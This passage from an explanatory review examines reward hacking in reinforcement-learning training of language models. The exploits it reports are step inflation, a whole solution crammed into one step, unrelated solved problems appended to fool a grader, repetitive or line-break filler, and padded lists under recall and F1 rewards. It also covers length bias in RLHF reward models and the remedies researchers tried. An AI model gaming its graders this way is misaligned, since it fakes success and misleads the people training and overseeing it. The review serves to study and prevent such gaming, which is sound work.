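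The mixture also improved accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 47.6, compared with 45.6 for the PRM alone and 43.8 for known answers alone. It also scored highest for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 43.3 compared with 40.3 for the PRM and 40.6 for known answers. The headline result, 53.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is weaker than it looks because most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions on which the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two methods 60% each. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixture averaged about 46 and known answers alone about 45.

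Known answers did not always make the reward safe. In another run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping the partial set of answers. For 360 training steps, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no visible harm. At training step 361, the model first produced very long, repetitive responses with correct final answers. The verifier checks only the final answer, so it gave them full reward. Rewards and accuracy had collapsed by training step 365, so the whole change took at most five model updates, one per training step.

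They concluded that these falsely rewarded responses caused the collapse, and tried to stop it by giving no reward to correct responses that a program flagged as repetitive. This didn't help much, because the program looked for exact repetition and the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms. Checking the final answer didn't prevent this, and the PRM missed it too, presumably because its training data had no such text. The evidence for the cause is mainly that the falsely rewarded responses appeared four training steps before the collapse, so their repetition could also have been an early symptom of a collapse already under way.

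### Four rewards from a written verdict

The graders described so far output a number for each step. Rahman and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter generative grader, which writes a judgement on each step and then a final verdict on the solution. They labelled its training data without known answers, by having a larger model check each solution 16 times and taking the majority judgement on each step. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO on 17,000 problems.

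They compared four ways of turning a verdict into an advantage. In the formulas below, $y$ is 1 if the grader's final verdict is that the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 if the response has a valid format.

The simplest, which they call process-aware, rewards only the verdict:

$$r = f \cdot y$$

Every token in a response gets the same GRPO advantage, $\hat{A}$. The grader reviews each step before giving a verdict, but the reward includes no step count that a policy could manipulate.

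The step-augmented reward adds 0.4 times the fraction of correct steps, $k/n$, to 0.6 times the verdict, as before, but now multiplies the sum by $f$ as well.

Selective advantage starts from the process-aware $\hat{A}$ and keeps it only where it agrees with the judgement on the individual step:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{sel}} = \begin{cases} \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct} \\ \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \text{ and the step is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

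The purpose is to stop punishing good steps in failed solutions and rewarding bad steps in successful ones.

The fourth design, global step-reward, divides each step's reward by the number of steps. The normalised sum of these rewards has a weight of 0.2, and $\hat{A}$ has a weight of 0.8.

Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition, selective advantage scored 44.0%, global step-reward 41.19% and process-aware rewards 41.13%. The step-augmented reward did worst of the four designs. Training on known answers gave 38%, while random rewards left the model at its starting level of 29.67%. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 1.1 points. The difference between the second and third designs is therefore negligible, and selective advantage's lead equals two to three AIME problems.

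The grader's written explanations appear to have helped more than its step judgements. With process-aware rewards, a grader that gives only a verdict produced 33.53% accuracy, one that also labels each step produced 34.0%, and one that explains each label produced 41.13%. The advantage of explaining shrinks to 3.3 points in the main results on six benchmarks. Accuracy on ProcessBench, a static test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, did not predict which grader would train the better policy. The grader without explanations scored 67.5 on it, compared with 65.7 for the grader with explanations.

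### Appending a solved problem

The format condition $f$ was added because the first runs failed without it. The policy would attempt the given problem, then add a different problem that it could solve, along with the solution. In one response, the correct answer to the given problem was 204, but the policy finished by correctly multiplying a two-number matrix by −1/2, then repeated it. The grader gave the response the full reward of 1.

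Models trained with graders that judged steps reached an average training reward of 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with the grader that gave only a verdict also collapsed, but not until about step 400. The exploit therefore works without step scores, because the grader checks whether the text contains a correct solution but not whether that solution answers the question.

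Rahman and colleagues stopped models from adding a second problem to the end of a response by imposing rules that a program can check. A response must have one answer tag, one boxed expression, and nothing after the answer.

### Step inflation and step reduction

Under the step-augmented reward, the average number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. Rahman and colleagues print two of the policy's solutions to the same problem, which asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both reach the right answer, 70, but the one from training step 80 has 19 reasoning steps and the one from training step 270 has 39. The later solution has separate steps for stating that the first numeral is in base $b$ and that the second one is.

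If a solution has no errors, the fraction $k/n$ is already 1, so splitting it into more steps doesn't raise the reward. Splitting helps on problems where some steps are wrong, and the policy apparently carries the habit over to problems it can solve. Grader mistakes probably add to the incentive, because wrongly rejecting one step lowers the reward by about 0.02 in a 19-step solution and 0.01 in a 39-step one.

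Selective advantage led to even greater growth, although its formula doesn't count steps. Rahman and colleagues explain that the grader had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the selection no longer separated good steps from bad ones. The formula also has a bias that they don't discuss. A step marked correct gets a positive advantage in a successful response and zero in a failed one, so no update directly makes such steps less likely. A policy that fills its responses with trivially true steps can therefore benefit when it succeeds, with little penalty when it fails.

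Under global step-reward, training was normal at first, but the model then began writing each solution as a single tagged step. The grader usually marked the first of the implied steps inside the tags as correct, which was enough for the whole solution to earn the full step reward.

Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the version of their method that subtracts a baseline from each step's score. With a baseline of 0.1, a response whose step scores add up to 0.6 gets 0.5 if it has one step and 0 if it has six. Their program treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines.

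In one such solution, the policy had to find the median to the shortest side of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It wrote a full page of coordinates as a single step and got the square root of 545, or about 23.3, instead of the correct answer, 30. A PRM gives a page-long step only one score, so it can't show where in the step the error occurred. Cheng and colleagues removed the incentive by computing the baseline over tokens and dividing it by the fixed maximum length, so the number of steps no longer affects how much the algorithm subtracts.

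Rahman and colleagues say that selective advantage and global step-reward failed "without step penalties", so the accuracies of 44.0% and 41.19% presumably come from runs with such a penalty. They never define the penalty, so a developer who wanted to use the best-scoring design would have to guess how large it was and whether it depended on the number of steps or on a limit.

### Formula, grader or baseline?

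We can separate the causes by asking whether a perfect grader would have prevented each failure. A perfect grader correctly decides whether each step is right and whether the whole response solves the problem.

| Behaviour | Reward in use | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a hundred needless steps | Sum of positive scores | Formula | Clip and Delta |
| Plans without calculation | Sum of positive and negative scores | Formula | Minimum |
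| Too many small steps | Fraction of correct steps | Formula | Reward the verdict only |
| Too many small steps | Selective advantage | Grader, with help from the formula | Undefined penalty |
| Whole solution in one step | Minimum, with a per-step baseline | Baseline | Token-level baseline |
| Whole solution in one step | Step rewards divided by step count | Formula and baseline | Undefined penalty |
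| Empty or irrelevant reply | Minimum, with the PRM alone | Grader, with help from the formula | Known answers for a tenth of the problems |
| Unrelated solved problem at the end | Verdict on the whole response | Grader | Format rules |
| Long repetition before a right answer | Minimum, with some known answers | Verifier and PRM | None that worked |

A grader that judged correctness perfectly would not have prevented the first three cases, because "Understand pattern" isn't false, a plan can be sound, and half of a correct calculation is still correct. Scoring usefulness instead could help with the first two, but that changes what the score measures. A more accurate grader wouldn't fix the per-step baseline either, because the bias arises after grading.

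Of these causes, the formula and the baseline have the strongest evidence, because researchers changed one of them, kept the same grader, and saw the behaviour change. Gao and colleagues replaced the plain sum with Clip and Delta, and Cheng and colleagues replaced it with the minimum. The grader's role is mostly inferred from the responses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a generative grader could recognise an empty reply, but they left that for future work. Rahman and colleagues used such a grader and don't report empty replies, but their format rules required an answer, so it isn't clear whether the grader or the rules explain the result.

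Removing step scores would not have prevented reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues' run with the verdict-only grader collapsed around training step 400. They also tried rewarding agreement with the majority of 16 responses. That run at first did as well as training with known answers, but it collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

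### Small models and checkable answers

Step scores can support stable training. The runs with Clip and Delta lasted five passes through the data without collapsing. The run that used the minimum step score and checked a tenth of the final answers also didn't collapse over its reported length. In both cases, the reward from the steps had a ceiling and something other than the PRM checked final answers. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues propose training with a PRM to reduce overthinking. They argue that outcome rewards favouring short correct solutions often overlook the quality of the reasoning.

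All of the evidence on exploitation here comes from mathematics problems and policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and Cheng and colleagues to 8,192, both far below the limits in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A longer limit gives a policy more room to pad, and the runs with selective advantage showed that long responses are harder to grade. Larger policies might find exploits sooner, or they might solve enough problems without exploits to gain less from them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments can't show what happens at larger sizes.

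Rahman and colleagues want to train models in fields without answer keys, such as creative writing and ethical reasoning, but they chose mathematics so that they could check the method. Without known answers to the test problems, the run in which the policy appended solved problems would have looked like a success, because the average reward climbed to its maximum within 100 training steps.

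## What happens when the reward counts items or pays for length?

Some rewards depend on how much a policy writes or how it formats the text, without judging any reasoning step. A program can count how many items from a reference list appear in a response, check that the answer is in a box, or count the response's tokens. Each of these can reward extra text that adds nothing.

### Recall, precision and F1

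Suppose a human reviewer found four faults in an essay and the policy has to list them. Recall is the share of the reviewer's items that the policy's list covers. Precision is the share of the policy's own items that match the reviewer's. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If the policy lists $n$ different items, $m$ of them match, and the reference has $k$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+k}$$

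| Policy's list | Items | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the surest fault | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A careful short list | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| A long list | 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Everything that might be wrong | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Recall ranks the list of twenty highest. Its denominator is fixed, so adding an item can raise the score but never lower it. Precision alone favours naming one fault and stopping, much as an average of step scores can favour a response with one good step. F1 ranks the careful list highest.

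However, F1 still rewards some guessing. Adding an item raises the expected F1 whenever its chance $q$ of matching a reference item not yet covered is greater than half the current F1. For the careful list, that threshold is 29%. If the reward were precision, it would be 67%, and if it were recall, any chance above zero would be enough. A policy with an F1 of 0.2 gains from guesses that are wrong almost nine times out of ten, so F1 discourages extra items least on the prompts where the policy does worst.

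### A grader that multiplied its critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where the policy they trained was itself a generative grader. It read two answers to a prompt, wrote critiques of them and named the better one. Rewarding only the correct choice gives a weak signal, because a grader that guesses is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and one 7-billion-parameter grader did so in 44%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that resembled a human reviewer's, and used another language model to compare the two.

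They first measured the resemblance by recall. The policy learned to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward and lowered its benchmark scores. Recall had looked like the best choice before training. On 49 critiques with hand-made labels, the most accurate recall measure agreed with the labels 94% of the time, while F1 with the same matching model agreed 86% of the time. But none of those critiques came from a policy trained to score well on recall, so the test couldn't show how easily a policy would exploit it.

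With F1, a response earned

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, b & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The cutoff leaves room for padding. A grader that has found all four of a reviewer's points can add up to seven wrong ones and still get the full bonus.

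Wang and colleagues then trained for longer, using F1 together with a learned model that predicted the reward where no human critique was available. Late in training, the policy repeated identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long and the bonus rose implausibly, while the reward for right choices fell.

They don't explain why repetition earned a higher bonus. The matching model may have counted every copy as another match. Suppose a grader writes two correct critiques and four wrong ones, and the reference contains four critiques. Its F1 is 0.4, which earns no bonus. If it writes each correct critique three times and every copy counts towards precision, precision rises from 0.33 to 0.6 while recall stays at 0.5. F1 is then 0.55, enough for the full bonus. The learned model may also have scored repetitive text too highly.

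To fix this, Wang and colleagues instructed the matching model to check first whether the response repeats the same arguments. They give no figures for the repetition before or after this change. The bonus raised the finished 7-billion-parameter grader's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%, calculated from the individual scores. Wang and colleagues report a higher average of 64.8%, which overstates the gain. They also used the finished grader as the reward for training another model. That model wrote shorter responses than one trained with a grader that had learned from right choices alone, and four judge models preferred its answers more often, by 52% to 39% on average.

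### Long lists of emotion words

The emotion-naming policy in *AffectGPT-RL* wrote its long lists even though its reward was already based on F1. The weakness was in what the metric counted. Before comparing the two lists, the program reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and maps the result to a broader category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related feelings. It then counts only the distinct categories in each list. It does this with five different wheels and averages the F1 scores.

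Synonyms therefore don't lower the score, but a near-synonym may still fall into a new category on one of the five wheels. By the usual threshold, at an F1 of 0.68, roughly what this model reached on its main test, adding that category raises the expected score if it has more than a 34% chance of being right.

The remedy was to multiply the reward by a penalty whenever the policy listed more words than the reference. The penalty counts words before any merging, so each synonym adds to the count. The table compares three versions, where $n$ is the number of words listed and $k$ the number in the reference.

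| Penalty when $n > k$ | Factor for 6 words against 3 | Test score | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | Overlong lists |
| $\log k / \log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 | Lists no longer overlong |
| $k / n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 | Lists no longer overlong |
| $1/(n-k+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 | Lists no longer overlong, but the reward degraded |

The penalties lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but the real loss may be smaller. The test uses the same kind of metric that the policy had learned to exploit, so the long lists may have inflated the score of 68.39. The two milder penalties averaged 68.00 and 68.05 over three runs, which is too close to rank them reliably.

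The logarithmic penalty is meant to be the mildest of the three, but it is the harshest when the reference has only one word. Because the logarithm of 1 is 0, adding a second word removes the whole reward, while the other two penalties would only halve it.

Even with the penalties, the finished model did worse than the model it was built on at classifying a speaker's sentiment as simply positive or negative. With audio, video and text as input, it scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower on four tests of this task. *AffectGPT-RL* attributes the drop partly to the policy still naming nuanced emotions where a simple label was enough.

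### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric reward is structured much like recall. The rubric lists criteria for a good answer, a grader decides which ones the response meets, and the reward is the share met, often weighted. Because the number of criteria is fixed, adding a paragraph carries no penalty, and even a small chance of meeting another criterion raises the expected reward. A policy that isn't shown the criteria therefore has an incentive to cover everything that might be on the list.

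Criteria that subtract points for irrelevant material reduce the incentive to add text, as negative scores for wrong steps do in a sum. A rubric can also include a criterion for concision, but a response that has already failed it loses no more points on that criterion by getting longer. This reasoning shows the direction of the incentive, but how much longer answers become in practice also depends on the grader, the weights and how readily the policy finds the extra points.

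Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, used a recall reward of this kind to train models to answer questions about charts. Before answering, the policy rebuilds the chart's data table, and it earns credit for every column heading in the reference table that it reproduces. The formula divides by the number of reference headings, so invented headings don't lower the reward. Sinha and colleagues don't report padded tables, perhaps because another part of the reward, which rewarded length directly, stopped giving credit when the whole response exceeded 400 tokens. The padding they did observe came from that length reward.

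### Filler in chart reasoning

*Chart-RVR* trained 3-to-4-billion-parameter vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. When Sinha and colleagues asked one of these models to reason step by step instead of answering directly, its accuracy on a standard set of chart questions fell from 82% to 42%. To encourage fuller reasoning, they added a reward of 1 for any response between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 for any other. The models also received separate rewards for format, the right answer, the chart type, the table, and the similarity of the reasoning to a reference solution.

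Some policies reached the required length by writing strings of line breaks or repeating identical steps. This usually happened early in training and could cause the policy to collapse suddenly and never recover. Sinha and colleagues say it often affected small models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning and suddenly had an incentive to write much more. Filler is an easy way for such a model to reach 150 tokens, and it earns the same length reward as an explanation.

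Sinha and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. Responses of at least 100 tokens now earned 0.5, and those over 150 earned the full reward, so that the policy could lengthen its reasoning gradually. More than five line breaks in a row reduced the reward to 0, which blocks filler made of line breaks but not repeated steps. The staged reward might reduce both kinds of filler, but a policy can still collect it by padding. Sinha and colleagues present these changes as practical fixes and don't compare runs with and without them.

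### Format and length in place of known answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, also paid for length, but with better results. They trained models on mathematics problems without checking a single answer. The format reward was 1 if the response put a valid mathematical expression in a box, whether or not it was correct. A response of $L$ tokens, with a limit of $L_{\max} = 3{,}072$, also received a length reward. With $x = L/L_{\max}$ and a turning point $p$ of 0.5, this was

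$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

The length reward peaks at 1,536 tokens and falls to −1 at the limit. A response with an invalid format can't earn a positive total, whatever its length.

The format reward alone did not encourage longer responses, because it is given only once and a second box adds nothing. When it was the only reward, responses became shorter, and accuracy rose for about 15 training steps and then levelled off. Part of that early gain may have come from the scoring program being able to read more of the answers. On 500 MATH problems, training on format raised the share of validly formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and the share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%.

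Adding the length reward to the format reward raised accuracy further. Averaged over three tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.6% before training, 51.6% with the format reward, 53.0% with a reward for correct answers, and 56.8% with the format and length rewards combined. More than half of the combined reward's lead over the correct-answer reward comes from two additional AIME problems. The correct-answer reward worked better for the 72-billion-parameter model and for models from the Llama and Mistral families. The combined reward is a good substitute for the correct-answer reward on some models, but these results don't establish that it is better.

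The falling half of the curve was essential. Xin and colleagues also tried a reward from earlier work that adds $L/L_{\max}$ to a reward of 1 for a right answer. By training step 54, 52.9% of responses were cut off at the length limit, which hurt accuracy. Responses grew even though a right answer was worth at least as much as any amount of length. One likely reason is that when all responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, GRPO's normalisation can magnify small differences in length, as it does with the fraction of correct steps.

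### Why did one design produce filler and the other apparently not?

| | *Chart-RVR* | Format and length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | Small vision-language models, weak at written reasoning | Mostly mathematics models |
| Full length reward | 150 to 400 tokens | 1,536 tokens, less on either side |
| Length reward with invalid format | Yes | No positive total |
| Reward for right answers | Yes | No |
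| Evidence on repetition | Filler observed, no rates given | Length of the longest repeated passage |

The difference in starting policies probably matters most. A mathematics model can write more by checking its work or trying another method, because it has already learned to do both. In Xin and colleagues' main run, responses got shorter for the first 30 training steps, while the policy learned the format, and only then got longer. Verification and other signs of reflection became more common, especially on hard problems. The chart models, by contrast, had to produce much longer reasoning from the start.

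Making the length reward conditional on format probably helped too, since a policy that fills its response with line breaks and never reaches an answer gets nothing. But filler followed by any valid boxed expression still gets the full length reward. No experiment changes only the starting policy or only this condition, so their separate contributions are unknown.

The evidence that repetition fell is also weaker than it seems. Xin and colleagues measured the longest repeated passage in a response as a share of the response's length. This share started high, mainly because the untrained model wrote one box after another, and dropped within 15 training steps. It also dropped in the run that rewarded right answers, so the improvement came mostly from learning the format. The share's later stability is more relevant, but the measure detects only exact copies, and Cheng and colleagues' policy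 had avoided a similar check by rephrasing.

Some exploitation remained. In a problem about two dog walkers, the trained policy reached the excluded answer of zero, wrote that it would solve the equation step by step again, and repeated the same lines of algebra. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that models may exploit length rewards through this kind of redundancy.

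## Why do rewards learned from human preferences lengthen answers, and does scoring segments help?

The chart and mathematics rewards just described gave longer responses higher scores because their designers wanted longer responses. Reward models that learn from human preferences often do the same, although nobody designs them to.

### How a reward model comes to favour length

No simple rule can check whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard loss for one pair is

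$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between their scores into a probability that people prefer $y_w$.

The loss depends only on that gap. Any feature that helps predict the preferred answer will lower it, whether or not people chose the answer for that reason, and length is an easy feature to learn. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data and found that people or their stand-ins preferred the longer answer in 55.7% to 63.1% of pairs. At 63.1%, a reward model that could use only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.631/0.369)$, or about 0.54. A real reward model uses other features too, but a length bonus still lowers the loss where those features don't clearly predict which answer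 was preferred.

There seem to be many such pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in each pair while the reward model trained, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. In most of the pairs that the model ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer was the preferred one. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer answer the higher score.

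Training a policy then amplifies the preference for longer answers. People comparing two answers pick the longer one only somewhat more often than not, but a policy controls the length of every answer, so it can increase its reward on every prompt by writing more. In WebGPT, one of the three datasets, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. The reward learned from these comparisons had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among eight responses to the same prompt. After training, the policy's answers had grown from 100 to 230 tokens.

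### A reward for nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues used three datasets. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical questions with upvoted answers, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO.

To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The fourth row of the table gives the share of the total reward gain that remained within bins.

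| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

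The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same bins. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, more responses shared bins, and the share was 15.1%. Stack's share is probably higher because its starting responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and paid for length alone:

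$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred policies trained on this reward about as often as those trained on learned rewards.

A preference for long answers among the judges does not quite explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty is responsible, because it discourages repetitive filler that the starting model would rarely write. Without that penalty, the RLCD policy wrote 163 tokens instead of 98, and its win rate dropped from 64% to 51%.

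They also tried to stop answers from growing longer. Stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model, explicit length penalties and discarding long outputs either left answers longer than the starting model's or kept the reward from rising. Changing the preference data worked better on one dataset, Stack. They removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and the policy then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. The judges preferred it to the standard policy 57% of the time. The same balancing left WebGPT's reward model barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy, and on RLCD it only lowered the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

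### Giving length its own head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, let the reward model learn the length preference and then threw that part away. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred, and a second term in the loss sorts out which head does what:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

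Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $r^Q$ and $r^L$ are the scores from the quality head and the length head. Minimising this term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features. The policy is then trained with only the quality head's score as its reward.

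The quality head reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) on held-out pairs from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy was still much higher on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. The ordinary reward model matched their preference on 86.8% of those pairs and on 39.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter answer, which is below chance. With the quality head, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%.

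One possible reason a reward can be uncorrelated with length and still often score the longer answer higher is that a batch mixes answers to many prompts. A reward model can give the longer of two answers to each prompt a higher score, but cancel out the overall correlation by giving lower scores to answers on prompts that attract long ones. Part of the gap may also be legitimate, if the longer answers that won were more obviously better.

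Policies trained with the two-headed reward model did improve. Chen and colleagues compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, choosing pairs with about the same average length. Eight students rated the answers and preferred those from the two-headed version at all three lengths tested. A simple penalty per token also helped, but less.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

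A penalty per token assumes that each extra token earns the same undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead measured the relation between length and reward. They first trained an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Then they trained a small network to predict the reward model's scores from response length alone. In the last stage, they alternated between training the two models every eight steps. They trained the reward model on preferences with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, then refitted the small network to the changed scores.

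The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in places falls slightly. A constant penalty large enough for the first stretch would therefore penalize longer answers too much.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained a policy on the new labels with DPO, a method that learns directly from preference pairs. The win rate compares the trained policy with the starting model and adjusts for length.

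| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Win rate of the policy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| With length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| Two heads | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted bias | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

With Gemma2-9B, bias fitting narrowed the accuracy gap from 33 points to 3. The policy's win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%, while its responses shrank from 267 to 189 tokens.

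Equal accuracy may not be the right target, though. The small network captures everything that length can predict, including any real tendency of longer answers to be better, so the penalty removes that tendency along with the bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend partly on length. They also did not test PPO, citing its cost. This matters because DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, while a policy trained online can shift to lengths and styles that the curve was not fitted to.

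*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that online training still needs such a correction. Standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of difficult user requests, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales rewards within each group of responses held the average at 1,178 tokens while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A judge's bias toward long answers can't explain that rise, because the answers hardly got longer.

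Some newer reward models may instead be biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem higher than a wrong one. The correct solution was either concise or rewritten at two to three times the length. DeBERTa, an older model, scored the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 81.2% and 56.2%, and three other newer models were also more accurate when the correct solution was concise. A policy trained on such a model might gain reward by cutting explanations that a reader needs.

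### Scoring segments by the model's uncertainty

All of these methods give one score to the whole answer. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores short segments, mainly to give the policy more precise feedback. They also claim that it avoids length hacking.

The method first cuts the text where it becomes hard to predict. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each answer and, before every token, assigns a probability $p(v)$ to each possible next token $v$. The entropy of that prediction is

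$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next. A token starts a new segment if the entropy exceeds a cutoff, which was 1.75 in the main runs. With natural logarithms, that is about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. After "the Four Noble", for example, the word "Truths" is nearly certain, so it should stay in the same segment. Because the frozen model also splits the policy's responses into segments during training, the policy can't move the boundaries just by becoming more confident.

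Nobody has labelled these segments as good or bad, so the reward model has to learn their scores from preferences between whole answers. It scores each of an answer's $T$ segments, and the average goes into the usual preference loss:

$$e(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Yin and colleagues chose the average after noticing that the preferred answers in their data seemed better throughout. They say other datasets may need a different rule.

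The next step normalises each score by its position. Openings such as greetings carry little information and tend to get low rewards. If training subtracted the same mean everywhere, those rewards would turn strongly negative and the policy would learn to skip the courtesies. Yin and colleagues instead fitted the typical reward and its spread at each relative position $p = t/T$, using 60,000 examples from the preference data:

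$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

They subtract the mean for that position from each segment's reward and divide by the spread.

Finally, they divide each normalised reward equally among the segment's tokens. For example, each token in a three-token segment with a reward of 0.6 gets 0.2. PPO then trains the policy to maximise the *sum* over the whole response.

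### From an average to a sum

The reward model thus learns from the average of the segment rewards, but the policy learns from their sum. Adding a constant to every segment's reward doesn't change which answer has the higher average, so the preference data can't determine whether a typical segment should score above or below zero. In a sum, as with step scores, a segment's sign determines whether writing it raises or lowers the total reward.

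Normalisation gives a segment that is typical for its position a reward of about 0, so an extra segment increases the total only if it scores better than typical. At the start of training, this removes the reward for simply adding segments. But the baseline for what is typical comes from old data. As the policy gets better at writing segments that the reward model scores highly, more of them score above zero, and longer responses again earn more reward.

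Using relative position could also encourage longer answers in a less obvious way. If a response doubles in length, the value of $p$ for every existing segment halves, and $\log p$ falls by 0.69. Low rewards for openings suggest that the fitted mean rises over the course of an answer. The existing segments would then be compared with a lower mean, and if the spread stays similar, their normalised rewards would rise without any change to their text.

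The experiments confirm that the choice of normaliser affects length. Yin and colleagues tried three simpler alternatives to the position-based normaliser, including no normalisation. With these, responses averaged 2,420 to 2,551 characters and the length-adjusted win rate was 17% to 20%, compared with 2,257 characters and 31% for the position-based normaliser.

### Better answers, but not shorter ones

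The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference model. The win rates are again adjusted for length, and the average response length in characters is in brackets.

| Reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89% (1,473) | 14.93% (1,271) | 16.31% (1,221) |
| One per answer | 27.05% (2,164) | 19.39% (1,542) | 21.20% (2,218) |
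| One per token | 27.82% (1,940) | 22.48% (1,687) | 23.84% (1,744) |
| One per segment | 31.05% (2,257) | 26.19% (1,795) | 25.11% (2,264) |

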